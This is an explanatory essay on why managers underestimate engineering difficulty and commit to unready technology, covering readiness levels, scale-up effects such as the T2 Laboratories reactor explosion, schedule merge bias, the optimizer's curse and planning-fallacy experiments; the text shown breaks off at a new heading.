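# Why managers underestimate engineering difficulty and commit to technology that is not ready

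## What it means for a technology to be unready

An unready technology is one that a project depends on but that nobody has yet shown to work in the form, size and conditions the project needs. Organisations often commit money to unready technology for chemical plants, weapons, spacecraft and power stations. Some of those projects finish late and far over budget, and some never work. A common explanation is that managers took an engineer's calculation that a machine could work to mean that it nearly did, and nobody found out how much work remained until construction had begun. That may well be true, but people tell this kind of story after any failure, so it needs checking, starting with what "ready" means.

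### Small cells and large panels

Perovskite solar cells are a current example of a technology that is only partly ready. They use a synthetic crystal that makers lay down from ink as a film much thinner than the silicon wafers in ordinary panels. In June 2026 the standard tables of solar records listed a perovskite cell from Hainan University that turned 28.0% of the light falling on it into electricity, about the same as the 28.1% achieved by the best large silicon cell. But the perovskite cell had an area of only 0.05 square centimetres, a square a little over two millimetres on a side, and a perovskite panel of 0.72 square metres reached only 19.3%, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). Perovskite lost almost nine percentage points between the record cell and the record panel, while silicon lost less than two.

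The panels have improved quickly since. ChinaTechNews' *China's Perovskite Solar Farm Outperforms Silicon System in Industrial Test* (2026) reported 22% efficiency in August for a panel the size of a dining table. In November the company UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales announced 19.6% for one the size of a door, 2.81 square metres. The same partners had reached 23.5% with a 30-centimetre square earlier in the year, according to Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026), so efficiency fell by nearly four points when they made the panel about thirty times larger. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Fabrication of Perovskite Solar Cells and Modules* that large panels across the field often lose both performance and stability.

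It is easy to confuse a device that physics allows with a panel that works, or a working panel with one that can compete with silicon. The tiny cell proves that physics allows a perovskite device this good. Companies can also build working panels. Panasonic began selling early glass-based products in September 2026 and Sekisui Chemical has launched a flexible film, according to Move the Needle's *Perovskite solar films move towards commercial roofs and windows* (2026). But nobody has yet shown that such panels can be made at the size, cost and reliability that buyers of silicon take for granted, and whether a factory makes money depends on that.

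A technology that performs well when first measured may still be unreliable. Researchers at the European Solar Test Installation in northern Italy left two perovskite panels from the same production batch outdoors from June 2024 to June 2025. Both had measured 14.1% efficiency indoors at the start. *Outdoor Measurements of Perovskite Modules* (2026) reports that one lost about 3 percentage points and the other lost so much more that the team dropped it from further analysis. According to TaiyangNews' *Outdoor Performance Of Perovskite Modules*, the first fell from about 15% to 12% outdoors and the second fell below 7%. Newer panels may last longer, but testing just two panels revealed a manufacturing problem that measuring a single good cell could not have.

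Manufacturing costs can also be hard to see from a working sample. Solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid inside an ordinary battery with a solid, work well as samples. InsideEVs reported that 85% of the cells the battery company Factorial makes on its pilot line are usable. At that rate, each usable cell costs as much as making about 1.18 cells, not counting any extra cost if the line runs too slowly.

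### Nine levels of readiness

Engineers use a standard scale to describe how far along a technology is. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-step version in 1974, and NASA adopted a nine-step version in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. Industry and other agencies adopted it with small changes. The table restates in plainer words the definitions from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

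| Technology readiness level (TRL) | What somebody has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle holds |
| 2 | The principle has a possible use, still on paper |
| 3 | Separate parts behave in the laboratory as the analysis predicted |
| 4 | The basic parts work together in a rough laboratory set-up |
| 5 | Fairly realistic parts work together in simulated conditions |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in conditions close to the real ones |
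| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned system works in real operating conditions |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The finished system has done its job in actual use |

A spacecraft fuel cell, which makes electricity by combining hydrogen and oxygen, illustrates the technology readiness levels. At level 3, its membrane and electrode have each performed as predicted in separate bench tests, but nobody has put them together. At level 6, a complete prototype runs in a chamber that imitates the vacuum and temperatures of orbit. At level 7, a nearly final version runs aboard a spacecraft. At level 9, the final unit has powered real missions, as the Space Shuttle's fuel cells did.

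According to NASA, a Shuttle fuel cell with a major improvement would start again at technology readiness level 1, while the original would stay at level 9. Moving an old device into a new environment, or changing how a factory makes it, also raises doubt about whether it is ready. A readiness level therefore applies to a particular design in a particular use, and a manager who knows that fuel cells are proven still knows very little about the one in the project plan.

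The usual advice is to commit to a product once its technology reaches level 6 or 7 on the scale. GAO's *TRA Guide*, a 2020 manual on readiness assessments, sets "at least a TRL 6 and preferably a TRL 7" as the point for moving from technology development to product development. Below level 6, the team is still making discoveries, which can't be scheduled. From level 6 on, a project can rely mostly on standard engineering practice, which people know how to plan. If a critical technology has not reached level 7 by the preliminary design review, the check before detailed design, GAO warns that the design lacks a solid technical basis and will probably change. A manager who finds a technology short of the required level can choose a mature alternative, negotiate easier requirements with the user, or keep developing the technology before committing.

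The difference between technology readiness levels 6 and 7 matters more than a single step suggests. US law calls for the technology in a major weapon programme to work in a "relevant environment" before full development starts, which is the wording of level 6. GAO counts a technology as mature only at level 7, except for satellites, where it accepts level 6 because testing in space is hard. Of 40 fast-track programmes, 18 did not meet GAO's standard when they began.

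The step is larger still for industrial plants. In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, level 5 is laboratory scale, level 6 is pilot scale and level 7 is a full-scale prototype. An air force can fly one prototype before it orders five hundred aircraft, but for a company that wants one refinery, the full-scale prototype would be the refinery itself. In practice, somebody has to commit at level 6 and accept the remaining uncertainty about how the plant will work at full scale.

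GAO states that a readiness assessment does not measure whether a project can meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. Manufacturing readiness has its own ten-level scale. A device can therefore be correctly rated at technology readiness level 7, with a prototype working in the field, before anyone knows how to make it in quantity at a price buyers would pay.

### The vocabulary of building at full size

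Scale-up means moving a process or machine from laboratory or pilot size to full working size. A pilot plant is a small but complete version of a plant, which a company builds to produce data rather than profit. Completeness matters because a company cannot learn what builds up in a recycling loop from a pilot plant that leaves the loop out.

Much of that data feeds the heat and mass balance, the equations that track all material and energy through a plant and so determine the size of its equipment. Suppose a plant must make 100 tonnes a day, and the designers guess that 80% of the feed becomes product. They size everything upstream for 125 tonnes of feed. If the real figure is 70%, the plant needs 143 tonnes, and every pump, pipe and furnace upstream is about an eighth too small, even though the equations were right.

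Cost growth is the increase from a project's estimated cost to its actual cost, after removing inflation. A plant that its owners estimated at $400 million and finished for $600 million in the same dollars had cost growth of 50%. Contingency is the money that estimators add to cover costs they have not yet identified. They can set it tolerably well for motorways because they have plenty of past motorways to judge from, but they have far fewer past projects to judge from when the technology is new. Merrow, who founded Independent Project Analysis, a firm that advises companies on large projects, writes in *Successful Management of New Technology Projects* that industry has delivered very few technologically innovative projects over the past 25 years.

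Concurrency means designing, building or producing a system while its technology is still in development. It saves time when development goes well, but otherwise the team has to change the drawings, the tooling and whatever it has already built.

### Two things people mean by scale

"We underestimated the scale of the engineering" can refer to the physical size of the object or to the amount of engineering work still to be done. The two can easily differ. A thousand kilometres of ordinary gas pipeline is enormous but needs almost no invention. The chevron, a saw-tooth edge on the back of a jet engine that reduces noise, only changes the shape of a nozzle, yet it took about seven years to get from basic concept to commercial aircraft. Fay Collier, a project manager at NASA, called that rise "almost meteoric".

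Managers can misjudge the size of what must be built or the work needed to build it. A manager who misjudges size assumes that what holds for a two-millimetre cell will hold for a door-sized panel. A manager who misjudges the work may know the panel is bigger but still schedule coating, sealing and lifetime testing as routine tasks when each is an open research problem. The second mistake is probably harder to catch, because a drawing shows how big the panel is but not how much is still unknown.

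### The claim as a chain

The claim that overconfidence about unready technology sinks projects has four links:

1. A calculation, or a bench result, shows that the technology is feasible.
2. Decision-makers read feasibility as near-readiness.
3. They fix a date and a budget on that reading.
4. The unknowns appear during construction, when changes are most expensive.

Changes made late in a project are expensive because finished work has to be redone. Correcting a wrong assumption early on takes only a new drawing, but two years later it also means demolishing the reactor, building a new one and paying the wages of everyone who is waiting.

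All four links have to hold. If decision-makers knew how unready the technology was and accepted the risk, the project may still have been a mistake, but overconfidence did not cause it. If they knew and understated the difficulty to win approval, which researchers call strategic misrepresentation, the remedy is different, because better forecasts do not help when people are hiding the forecast. GAO reports that overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology led to cost growth and delay in many programmes. The experts it consulted see the same optimism in technology developers as well as programme managers, which complicates the idea that engineers are realistic and executives are not.

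No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Theory can explain why feasibility is a poor guide to readiness, but it cannot show what any manager believed. Forecasting experiments can show that people underestimate work, though the work is usually a small task of their own and not a refinery. Statistics on many projects can test whether early commitment to unready technology goes with cost growth, but not whether managers deceived themselves or their boards. Testimony from inside a project is evidence of what people believed, though memory and blame distort it. A trial of a remedy can show that a practice improves results without showing which link it repaired. Case histories can follow one project through every link, but someone selected that project, and it may not be typical.

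Much of the writing on this subject consists of famous failures, and failures alone can't show how risky unready technology is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 projects fail, and an investigator finds that 90 of those failures depended on unready technology. If 500 of the 1,000 projects depended on unready technology, then 82% of those 500 succeeded. If only 100 did, then 90% of them failed, and committing to unready technology was a very bad risk. The investigator would have the same evidence in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how many projects started with unready technology and succeeded, and those projects are seldom investigated.

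## How a correct calculation can mislead about a working machine

A calculation can contain no mistakes and still make an unbuilt machine look better than the finished one will be. Part of the gap between a feasible technology and a ready one comes from this arithmetic, and would exist even if every manager were cautious and every engineer honest. A disappointing result is therefore only weak evidence that anyone was overconfident.

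### Losses that only subtract

An engineer's first calculation usually describes an ideal machine, because the equations for it are the simplest. The real machine performs worse because friction wastes power, seals leak, brackets add weight, impurities coat the pipes and maintenance stops production. Very few of the effects left out of the calculation make the machine perform better.

Suppose a first estimate leaves out ten effects, each worth 2% of a plant's output. If each were as likely to help as to hurt, they would mostly cancel, and output would typically land about 6% above or below the estimate. If all ten hurt, output would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the estimate, even though each omission was too small for anyone to dispute.

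In *Rho-Isp Revisited and Basic Stage Mass Estimating*, Kibbey models the Atlas V, a large American rocket. In this model, the engines with their pipework and supporting structure weigh about 2.7 times as much as the engines alone. The engines make up 1.6% of the rocket's lift-off weight, and the full assembly makes up 4.5%. A designer who counted only the propellant, tanks and engines would miss nearly 3% of the weight.

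Experienced engineers know this and add an allowance for losses, but for a new process they have few finished plants to base it on, just as they do for contingency.

### Small differences between large numbers

Missing 3% of the weight may sound harmless, but some machines depend on a margin smaller than that. The standard example is a rocket that reaches orbit in a single stage, without dropping empty tanks on the way. The share of its lift-off mass that remains when the propellant has gone depends on just two numbers, the change in speed it needs and the speed of its exhaust:

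share remaining = e^(−speed needed ÷ exhaust speed)

*Rocket Equation*, a worked example on the New Mars forum, puts the speed needed at about 9.3 km/s, including manoeuvres in orbit and the start of the return. Good engines burning hydrogen and oxygen have an exhaust speed of about 4.413 km/s. With these figures, 12.2% of the rocket's starting mass remains after the burn.

A rocket weighing 1,000 tonnes at lift-off needs 878 tonnes of propellant, which leaves 122 tonnes for everything else. If the structure and engines take 105 tonnes (10.5%), the payload is about 17 tonnes (1.7%). If the structure and engines turn out 16% heavier than planned, they weigh 122 tonnes and the rocket can carry no payload. Each 1% increase in their mass reduces the payload by about 6%. A 2% shortfall in exhaust speed cuts the payload by nearly a third.

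The equation is exact, and the conclusion that a payload is possible follows correctly from it. But payload is the small difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest error in either becomes a large error in the answer. Even the 10.5% is optimistic, because the hydrogen-burning first stage of the Delta IV, another American rocket, is between 11% and 12% hardware by weight, according to Kibbey's figures. A single-stage rocket built in that proportion would have a payload of between 0.4% and 1% of its lift-off mass, and the Delta IV stage never had to carry a heat shield or return to Earth. The designers of the X-30, an American spaceplane intended to reach orbit in one stage, were also working with a thin margin.

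The same 16% error does far less harm on an easier mission. In one exercise in the textbook chapter *Worked Examples*, a rocket with a 6% structural share must provide 6 km/s, and about 9.8% of its lift-off mass is payload. If the structure is 16% heavier, the payload falls by only about a tenth.

Factories can have the same weakness. A company that expects to make something for $95 and sell it for $100 loses its whole profit if the cost turns out just over 5% higher, and few people can estimate the cost of a new process that closely.

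### What changes with size

A chemical vessel that is ten times larger in every dimension holds 1,000 times as much material. If the material gives off heat as it reacts, the vessel produces 1,000 times the heat. But it has only 100 times the surface area, so each square metre of wall has to shed ten times as much heat.

Fauske & Associates, a firm that tests hazardous reactions, gives the example of a reactor that holds about 7,250 litres of stirred liquid. It has 15.1 square metres of cooling surface, or about 2 square metres for every 1,000 litres. A one-litre vessel of the same shape has about 40 square metres for every 1,000 litres. A chemist can therefore run a reaction in a flask without noticing that it needs cooling.

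This happened at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida that made a petrol additive. One of its owners ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor that sometimes needed heating but never cooling, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's accident report, *T2 Laboratories Inc* (2009). The company then went straight to a reactor of about 9,300 litres (2,450 gallons), roughly 21 times larger in each dimension. Three of the first ten full-size batches heated up unexpectedly. T2 added cooling to the first step, kept adjusting the recipe and told its investors after batch 11 that the start-up had succeeded. It later made the batches a third larger. In December 2007, during batch 175, the cooling failed and the reactor exploded, killing four people and injuring 32.

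Once a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, defines this as the start of a thermal runaway. At T2 the runaway also set off a second reaction, between the sodium metal and the solvent. That reaction began above about 199°C, but the laboratory tests had never gone above 193°C.

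The CSB concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, but could not tell which part had failed. A valve might have stuck, or mineral scale might have built up in the cooling jacket. T2 ran these parts until they broke and did no preventive maintenance. A calculation for a clean jacket with working valves would have left out these faults. They could only reduce cooling, which made the difficulty of cooling a large reactor worse.

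Like any well-known failure, T2 doesn't show how often scale-up goes wrong. It also doesn't show that engineers can't predict the effect of size, since a consultant had told the company to carry out a hazard study and CSB found no evidence that it ever did. Engineers can foresee the problem if they rework the heat balance for the larger vessel instead of assuming that it will behave like the flask.

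Mixing also changes with size, and redoing the calculation for the larger tank doesn't remove the difficulty. In a turbulent stirred tank, the power a stirrer needs rises with the cube of its speed and the fifth power of its diameter. If designers make the tank and stirrer ten times larger in each dimension and keep the stirrer speed the same, the contents blend as quickly as before, but the stirrer needs 100,000 times the power to mix 1,000 times the liquid. If they keep the power per litre the same instead, the stirrer turns about 4.6 times more slowly and blending takes about 4.6 times as long. An ingredient that spread through the flask in ten seconds then takes about 46, and during that time it may react with whatever is nearest to it and make the wrong product.

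No full-size tank can match the flask in cooling, blending time and power per litre all at once. The designers have to choose which of these to give up, and they need a pilot plant, or long experience with similar liquids, to know which choice will still let the reaction work.

### Needing everything on the same day

Most projects that use unready technology need several new components to work together. If a project has ten new components and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.9^10, or 35%. With twenty components it is 12%. Each component's manager can truthfully report that it will probably be ready, even though the project will probably be late.

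This calculation assumes that the components succeed or fail independently, which they seldom do. Suppose all ten depend on one test stand, which has a 5% chance of breaking down and delaying them all. If each component still has a 90% chance overall, the chance that all ten are ready rises to about 55%. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be 90%. Multiplying the separate chances gives too low a figure when components share causes of delay.

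Competition for engineers lowers the chance that all the components are ready at once. If ten teams share too few engineers, rescuing one component delays another. In the extreme case, exactly one component is always late, and each is late equally often. Each is then ready 90% of the time, but all ten are never ready together. Ten components that are each 90% likely to be ready can therefore have anywhere from a 0% to a 90% chance of all being ready, so an engineer needs to know how their delays are related before giving a figure. If all delays are independent, giving every component a fallback that is also 90% likely to be ready raises the chance of a complete set from about 35% to about 90%.

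The same arithmetic applies to project schedules when parallel tasks must all finish before the next step can begin. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all the tests finish on time is 36% with two tests and 22% with three such tests.

The average delay grows as well. Suppose two parallel tasks each take 8, 10 or 12 weeks with equal probability. Each averages 10 weeks, so a planner might allow 10 weeks for the pair. But the slower of the two takes 10.9 weeks on average, and the slowest of ten such tasks takes almost 12. The work isn't finished until every task is, so an early finish on one can't make up for a late finish on another.

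In 2011 the delivery milestone for the US Coast Guard's third National Security Cutter was already five days behind schedule and had 57 tasks leading directly into it. Even if each task had a 99% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance of all 57 doing so would have been only 56%. The schedule still had 3,920 activities to go, and the programme's latest management review had identified only one risk. Nobody had analysed how the risks combined, because the contract did not require it.

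The people who developed critical path scheduling, the standard method for working out a project's finish date, knew about the problem and wrote about it, according to ENR's *You Can't Always Get What You Want*. The usual scheduling software still gives a single date.

GAO recommends simulating the schedule many times with varying task lengths. This captures the merging, but it includes only the delays that somebody thought of. *The Hidden Biases in Production Planning* uses the construction of ammonia plants to show that simulations built from individual tasks often miss rare but very long delays.

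### Choosing the proposal that looks best

Organisations usually choose a project from several candidates, and choosing the one with the highest estimated value tends to select an overestimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose a company estimates the value of ten proposals, each truly worth $100 million. The estimates are unbiased but have a standard deviation of $20 million, so about two-thirds fall between $80 million and $120 million. The highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the company expects about $131 million from a project worth $100 million.

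The overstatement is 0.56 standard deviations with two proposals and 1.03 with four, according to the paper's figures, which are reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). Adding proposals makes the winner look better even when the added proposals are no better than the others.

The proof is short. Compare the chosen proposal with whichever one is truly best:

- The chosen proposal has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best one.
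- Its true value can't be higher than that of the truly best one.
- So its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best one's estimate exceeds the best one's true value.
- That last excess is zero on average, because the estimates are unbiased.

The chosen proposal is therefore overestimated on average whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong one.

Ten identical proposals are an extreme case. When proposals differ in true value, the best one often wins on merit and the overstatement shrinks, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three proposals whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, their paper gave an overstatement of 0.22 standard deviations. Their *Correction* (2007) traced that figure to a simulation error and raised it to 0.54. Errors that the proposals share also reduce the effect. If ten designs all rely on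 the same guess about how long a catalyst lasts, a wrong guess shifts all ten estimates together and gives no design an advantage.

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what such projects are usually worth, and to pull harder when the estimate is less certain. This typical value is known as a prior. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, give a formula that works when both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve. For unbiased estimates it comes to:

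corrected value = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = S² ÷ (S² + E²)

Suppose projects are typically worth $100 million, and their true values have a standard deviation, S, of $10 million. An estimate can be corrected by multiplying its distance from $100 million by a weight, w, equal to S²/(S² + E²), where E is the standard deviation of the estimating error. A proven process has an estimate of $110 million with an error of $5 million, so w is 0.8 and the corrected value is $108 million. A new process has an estimate of $130 million with an error of $20 million, so w is 0.2 and the corrected value is $106 million. The new process has a raw estimate $20 million higher than the proven one, but its corrected value is $2 million lower. An organisation that compares raw estimates will tend to pick the technology it knows least about.

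The weak point is the prior. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities should come from, and readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the LessWrong forum, raised the same objection. Estimates for first-of-a-kind plants most need correcting, but these plants have the fewest past projects to supply a prior.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much of a real overrun comes from selection. They studied 5,610 highway contracts that California awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion, and the work cost $27.65 billion. Using their model, they estimate that selection accounts for 67% of the $2.77 billion overrun and that bids that were too low across the board account for 24%. The ranges are wide, from 49% to 82% for selection and from zero to 45% for general bias. When they used the state engineers' cost estimates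 as the prior, the overrun shrank to $0.63 billion.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, simulated the selection of road and rail projects from 461 Swedish proposals. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and then picked the 100 proposals with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%, and errors of 50% produced about 30%. They were responding to Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects and had argued that honest mistakes would scatter evenly around zero, so persistent overruns must come from deception. The simulation shows that selecting projects by their estimates can produce such overruns without deception, though Eliasson and Fosgerau acknowledge that it doesn't rule deception out. They also found that choosing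 by estimated value gave much better projects than choosing at random, even when the estimates were poor.

These are ordinary roads and railways. Quirk and Terasawa had applied the same reasoning to new technology twenty years before Smith and Winkler, in *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1986). They showed that under certain conditions costs are underestimated more as uncertainty grows, so first-of-a-kind projects should have the largest underestimates. Their result is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of the overrun on a real first-of-a-kind project comes from selection and how much from optimism. The proportions in California may not carry over to such projects, because new technology could easily make both effects larger.

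### When a rough calculation is good enough

Theory gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Calculating their size requires knowing how many losses the estimate left out, how closely the components depend on one another and how widely the estimates scatter. For new technology, those numbers come only from finished projects. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) reviewed studies of weapons, public works and process plants, and found that estimating errors depended mainly on how fully the designers had defined the system, how much it changed afterwards and how much new technology it contained. A plant designed from measured data may also behave differently from one designed from calculated data, and theory cannot determine the size of that difference.

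Rough calculations often work. Kibbey used a formula a few lines long to estimate whether a denser solid propellant would improve the boosters of NASA's Space Launch System. The formula and a full analysis of the flight path both led to the conclusion that the gain was too small to be worth the trouble. The formula compared two similar solid propellants, and the decision did not depend on a fine margin.

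A similar shortcut, assuming that two rocket stages of the same volume weigh the same when empty, failed when it had to cover a bigger change. Based on the kerosene-burning Atlas V, it predicted that propellant would make up 82% of the mass of the Delta IV's hydrogen stage, but the published figure is 88.7%. Kibbey then tried several more detailed models and kept one that matched the Delta IV closely. Because the model was chosen for that match, the match is only weak evidence that the model is right. Early predictions of the energy needed for laser fusion had to extrapolate much further than from one rocket to another.

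A calculation that leaves out only losses is more reliable when it shows that a machine won't work than when it shows that it will. At an exhaust speed of 3.432 km/s, which is high for an engine burning kerosene, only 6.7% of a single-stage rocket's lift-off mass remains once the propellant is gone. The Atlas V stage is about 7% hardware, so a rocket built like it could not reach orbit in one stage even with an empty cargo bay, and including the omitted friction would only make things worse. But an estimate borrowed from a different machine can be wrong in either direction. The shortcut's 82% would have ruled out the hydrogen rocket too, because it implies hardware weighing about 19% of the lift-off mass when only 12.2% is available, yet hardware as light as the real Delta IV's would just have fitted.

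## Experiments on how people predict their own work

Careful, honest estimates can disappoint because they leave out losses, because several tasks must all finish together, or because people choose the highest figure. Psychologists have looked for a further error in the estimators themselves. They ask people to predict when they will finish a piece of work, then compare the prediction with the actual completion date. Participants usually have nothing to gain from a false answer, so these experiments can show whether people are honestly mistaken.

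The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) introduced the term "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction*. They had seen that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even though they remember missing earlier schedules. Later authors usually cite the version published in 1979. Kidd had already found in 1970 that engineers consistently underestimated how long overhauls of power station equipment would take.

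### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that planners work from the details of their own plan. A building finishes on time only if the deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, for the same reason that ten components are seldom all ready on the same day. People judge this combined chance poorly. Adding a margin doesn't help much, because they set it by adjusting their original estimate and stay too close to that estimate.

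People can predict how long a project will take from its details, or they can ignore the details and ask how long such projects usually take. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) called these approaches the inside view and the outside view. Reference class forecasting is a formal version of the outside view.

The best-known illustration is Kahneman's own experience on a team writing a school curriculum on thinking under uncertainty. The seven members estimated that a first version of the textbook would take between 18 months and three years. The leader then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long other teams had taken from the same stage. The expert replied that most had never finished and that the rest had taken five to nine years, according to the version quoted by Jørgensen and Moløkken in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*. Even the longest estimate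 was two years shorter than the fastest of the teams that finished had taken. The expert knew this record but had not thought to use it, and was as surprised by the answer as everyone else.

The figures changed in later tellings. In Kahneman and Lovallo's version, the team's estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. About 40% of comparable teams gave up, the others took seven to ten years, and this team took eight. This is an anecdote, told from memory by someone using it to illustrate a theory, but it describes the mistake clearly.

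The outside view requires a record of past cases. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts are nearly unique, and suggested changing the question in such cases. People estimate what a new product will cost by adding up the costs of its parts, but if they are asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget, they are more likely to think of other new products and what happened to them.

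### Students and their deadlines

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on Canadian psychology students. The table gives the average number of days students predicted they would take and the average they took, counting only those who finished. The last column includes all the students.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted date |
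|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Academic work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Chores and other non-academic tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| Computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The students were on average 74% sure of meeting the date they predicted for the academic work, but only 37% met it. The thesis writers also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by then. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes another experiment by the same researchers, in which students named a date by which they were 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 45% finished by that date.

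Students who predicted longer times for their theses did usually take longer (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77). An organisation's estimators can therefore rank its projects correctly by duration and still be wrong about how long each one will take.

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say what they were thinking while they made predictions about their own work. On average, 71% of their remarks were about how they would carry out the plan, and 3% were about what might get in the way. The students hardly ever mentioned earlier problems with similar work, though most could describe one when asked.

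Students who recalled their usual finishing times just before predicting were about as optimistic as those who didn't. Another group worked out the date on which they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, then described how that might happen. On average, this group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But the typical error for an individual was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who did not do the exercise. The exercise removed the average bias because about as many students now guessed too late as too early, but it did not make individual predictions more accurate.

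Outsiders were more pessimistic about finish times but not more accurate. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 other students a description of one person's computer exercise, including that person's own prediction, and asked when the person would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the people doing the work had predicted 5.5 and the actual average was 6.8. The observers' predictions were off by 2.7 days on average and those of the people doing the work by 1.8, a difference small enough to be chance. A sceptical outsider may expect a delay without knowing how long it will be.

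These results are hard to apply to engineering because the people studied misjudged when they would get round to a task, whereas a manager who schedules a new process as routine misjudges how much work there is. The computer exercise took about an hour, so a student who finished it a day late had put it off or been busy with something else. Students who had deadlines for their academic work predicted they would finish in 5.9 days, had 12.9 days available and took 11.0. In another study, Canadians expecting a tax refund predicted that they would send in their forms a month early, and sent them about two weeks early, as they usually did. *Backward planning*, a later study of how to improve predictions, mentions evidence of underestimates in work-related tasks too, but late completion alone can't show whether someone misjudged the amount of work or when they would do it.

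### Professionals and their ranges

Studies of software developers are more relevant here, because they usually measure hours of work instead of dates. In many of them, developers give a range as well as a single estimate. A developer is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true value nine times out of ten.

People are generally badly calibrated. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give ranges they are 98% sure contain a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, the true value typically falls outside the range more than a quarter of the time, rather than the expected 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature are an exception; they make the same kind of forecast every day and learn the result the next.

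Software developers get far less practice. *Better Sure than Safe?*, by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, examined more than 100 projects at six organisations. About 30% of the projects had used ranges to estimate effort, but only three had recorded the actual hours in a way that allowed a comparison. In those three, the estimators had meant that a result outside the range was very unlikely, but the ranges contained the actual effort for 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities.

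Those developers weren't especially optimistic. Their estimates for the three whole projects were off by only 15%, 6% and 13%, and if anything they tended to set the bottom of a range too high. They overestimated how precisely they could predict each activity, but many of the errors cancelled out. This overconfidence still matters, because a team that trusts its ranges will set aside too little contingency.

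In a second study by the same researchers, twenty professionals at a Norwegian software firm estimated the hours needed for a project that the firm had already completed, though none of them knew it. The project had taken about 2,400 hours. Their estimates ranged from 220 to 2,286 hours and averaged 1,088, so all of them were too optimistic, and only two of the twenty 90% ranges reached the actual figure. When they discussed the project in teams of four, the average estimate rose to 1,548 hours, and two of the five team ranges included the actual figure.

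All twenty were predicting the same project, though, so bad luck there would have made all their predictions look poor. The project's leader recalled no exceptional problems, but the firm's original estimate had also been about half the real figure, and it is hard to know whether the project was typical.

People don't seem to adjust their ranges to the level of certainty they are asked for. Jørgensen and colleagues divided 105 students into four groups and asked them to estimate the same programming task as a range, with 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% certainty depending on the group. A 99% range should be nearly four times as wide as a 50% one, but the typical width in all four groups was about 0.7 or 0.8 of the estimate.

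Narrow ranges also make a better impression. The researchers showed 37 software professionals the records of two developers who had made identical best guesses and both claimed 90% confidence in their ranges. One gave narrow ranges that contained three of the five actual results, and the other gave wide ranges that contained four. When asked whose estimates they would prefer as a project manager, 35 chose the narrow ones. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range "will be interpreted as a total lack of competence". A developer who understands the uncertainty may therefore hide it. In that case, some overconfident estimates would be close to strategic misrepresentation, even if nobody set out to deceive.

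People slowly get better at judging the uncertainty in their estimates when they practice with feedback. In a study by Jørgensen and Moløkken, twelve professionals estimated 30 maintenance tasks, giving ranges meant to contain the actual figure 90% of the time, and learned that figure after each task. Their ranges contained 64% of the results in the first ten tasks and 81% in the last ten. Few people who build first-of-a-kind plants will finish enough of them to get this much practice. Surveys of company executives have also found ranges that are too narrow.

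Jørgensen and Moløkken then tested the effect of reminding people of past estimation errors. They gave 19 teams at one company the same specification, and asked nine of them to write down how far similar projects had strayed from their estimates before giving a range they were "almost sure" of. On average, these nine teams said that about a third of similar projects had overrun by more than 50%, yet their maximum averaged only 46% above their estimate. The ten teams without the reminder averaged 50% above. The reminder did raise the minimum, from 71% to 88% of the estimate, because the teams could remember hardly any project that had come in well under.

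### A client's wish

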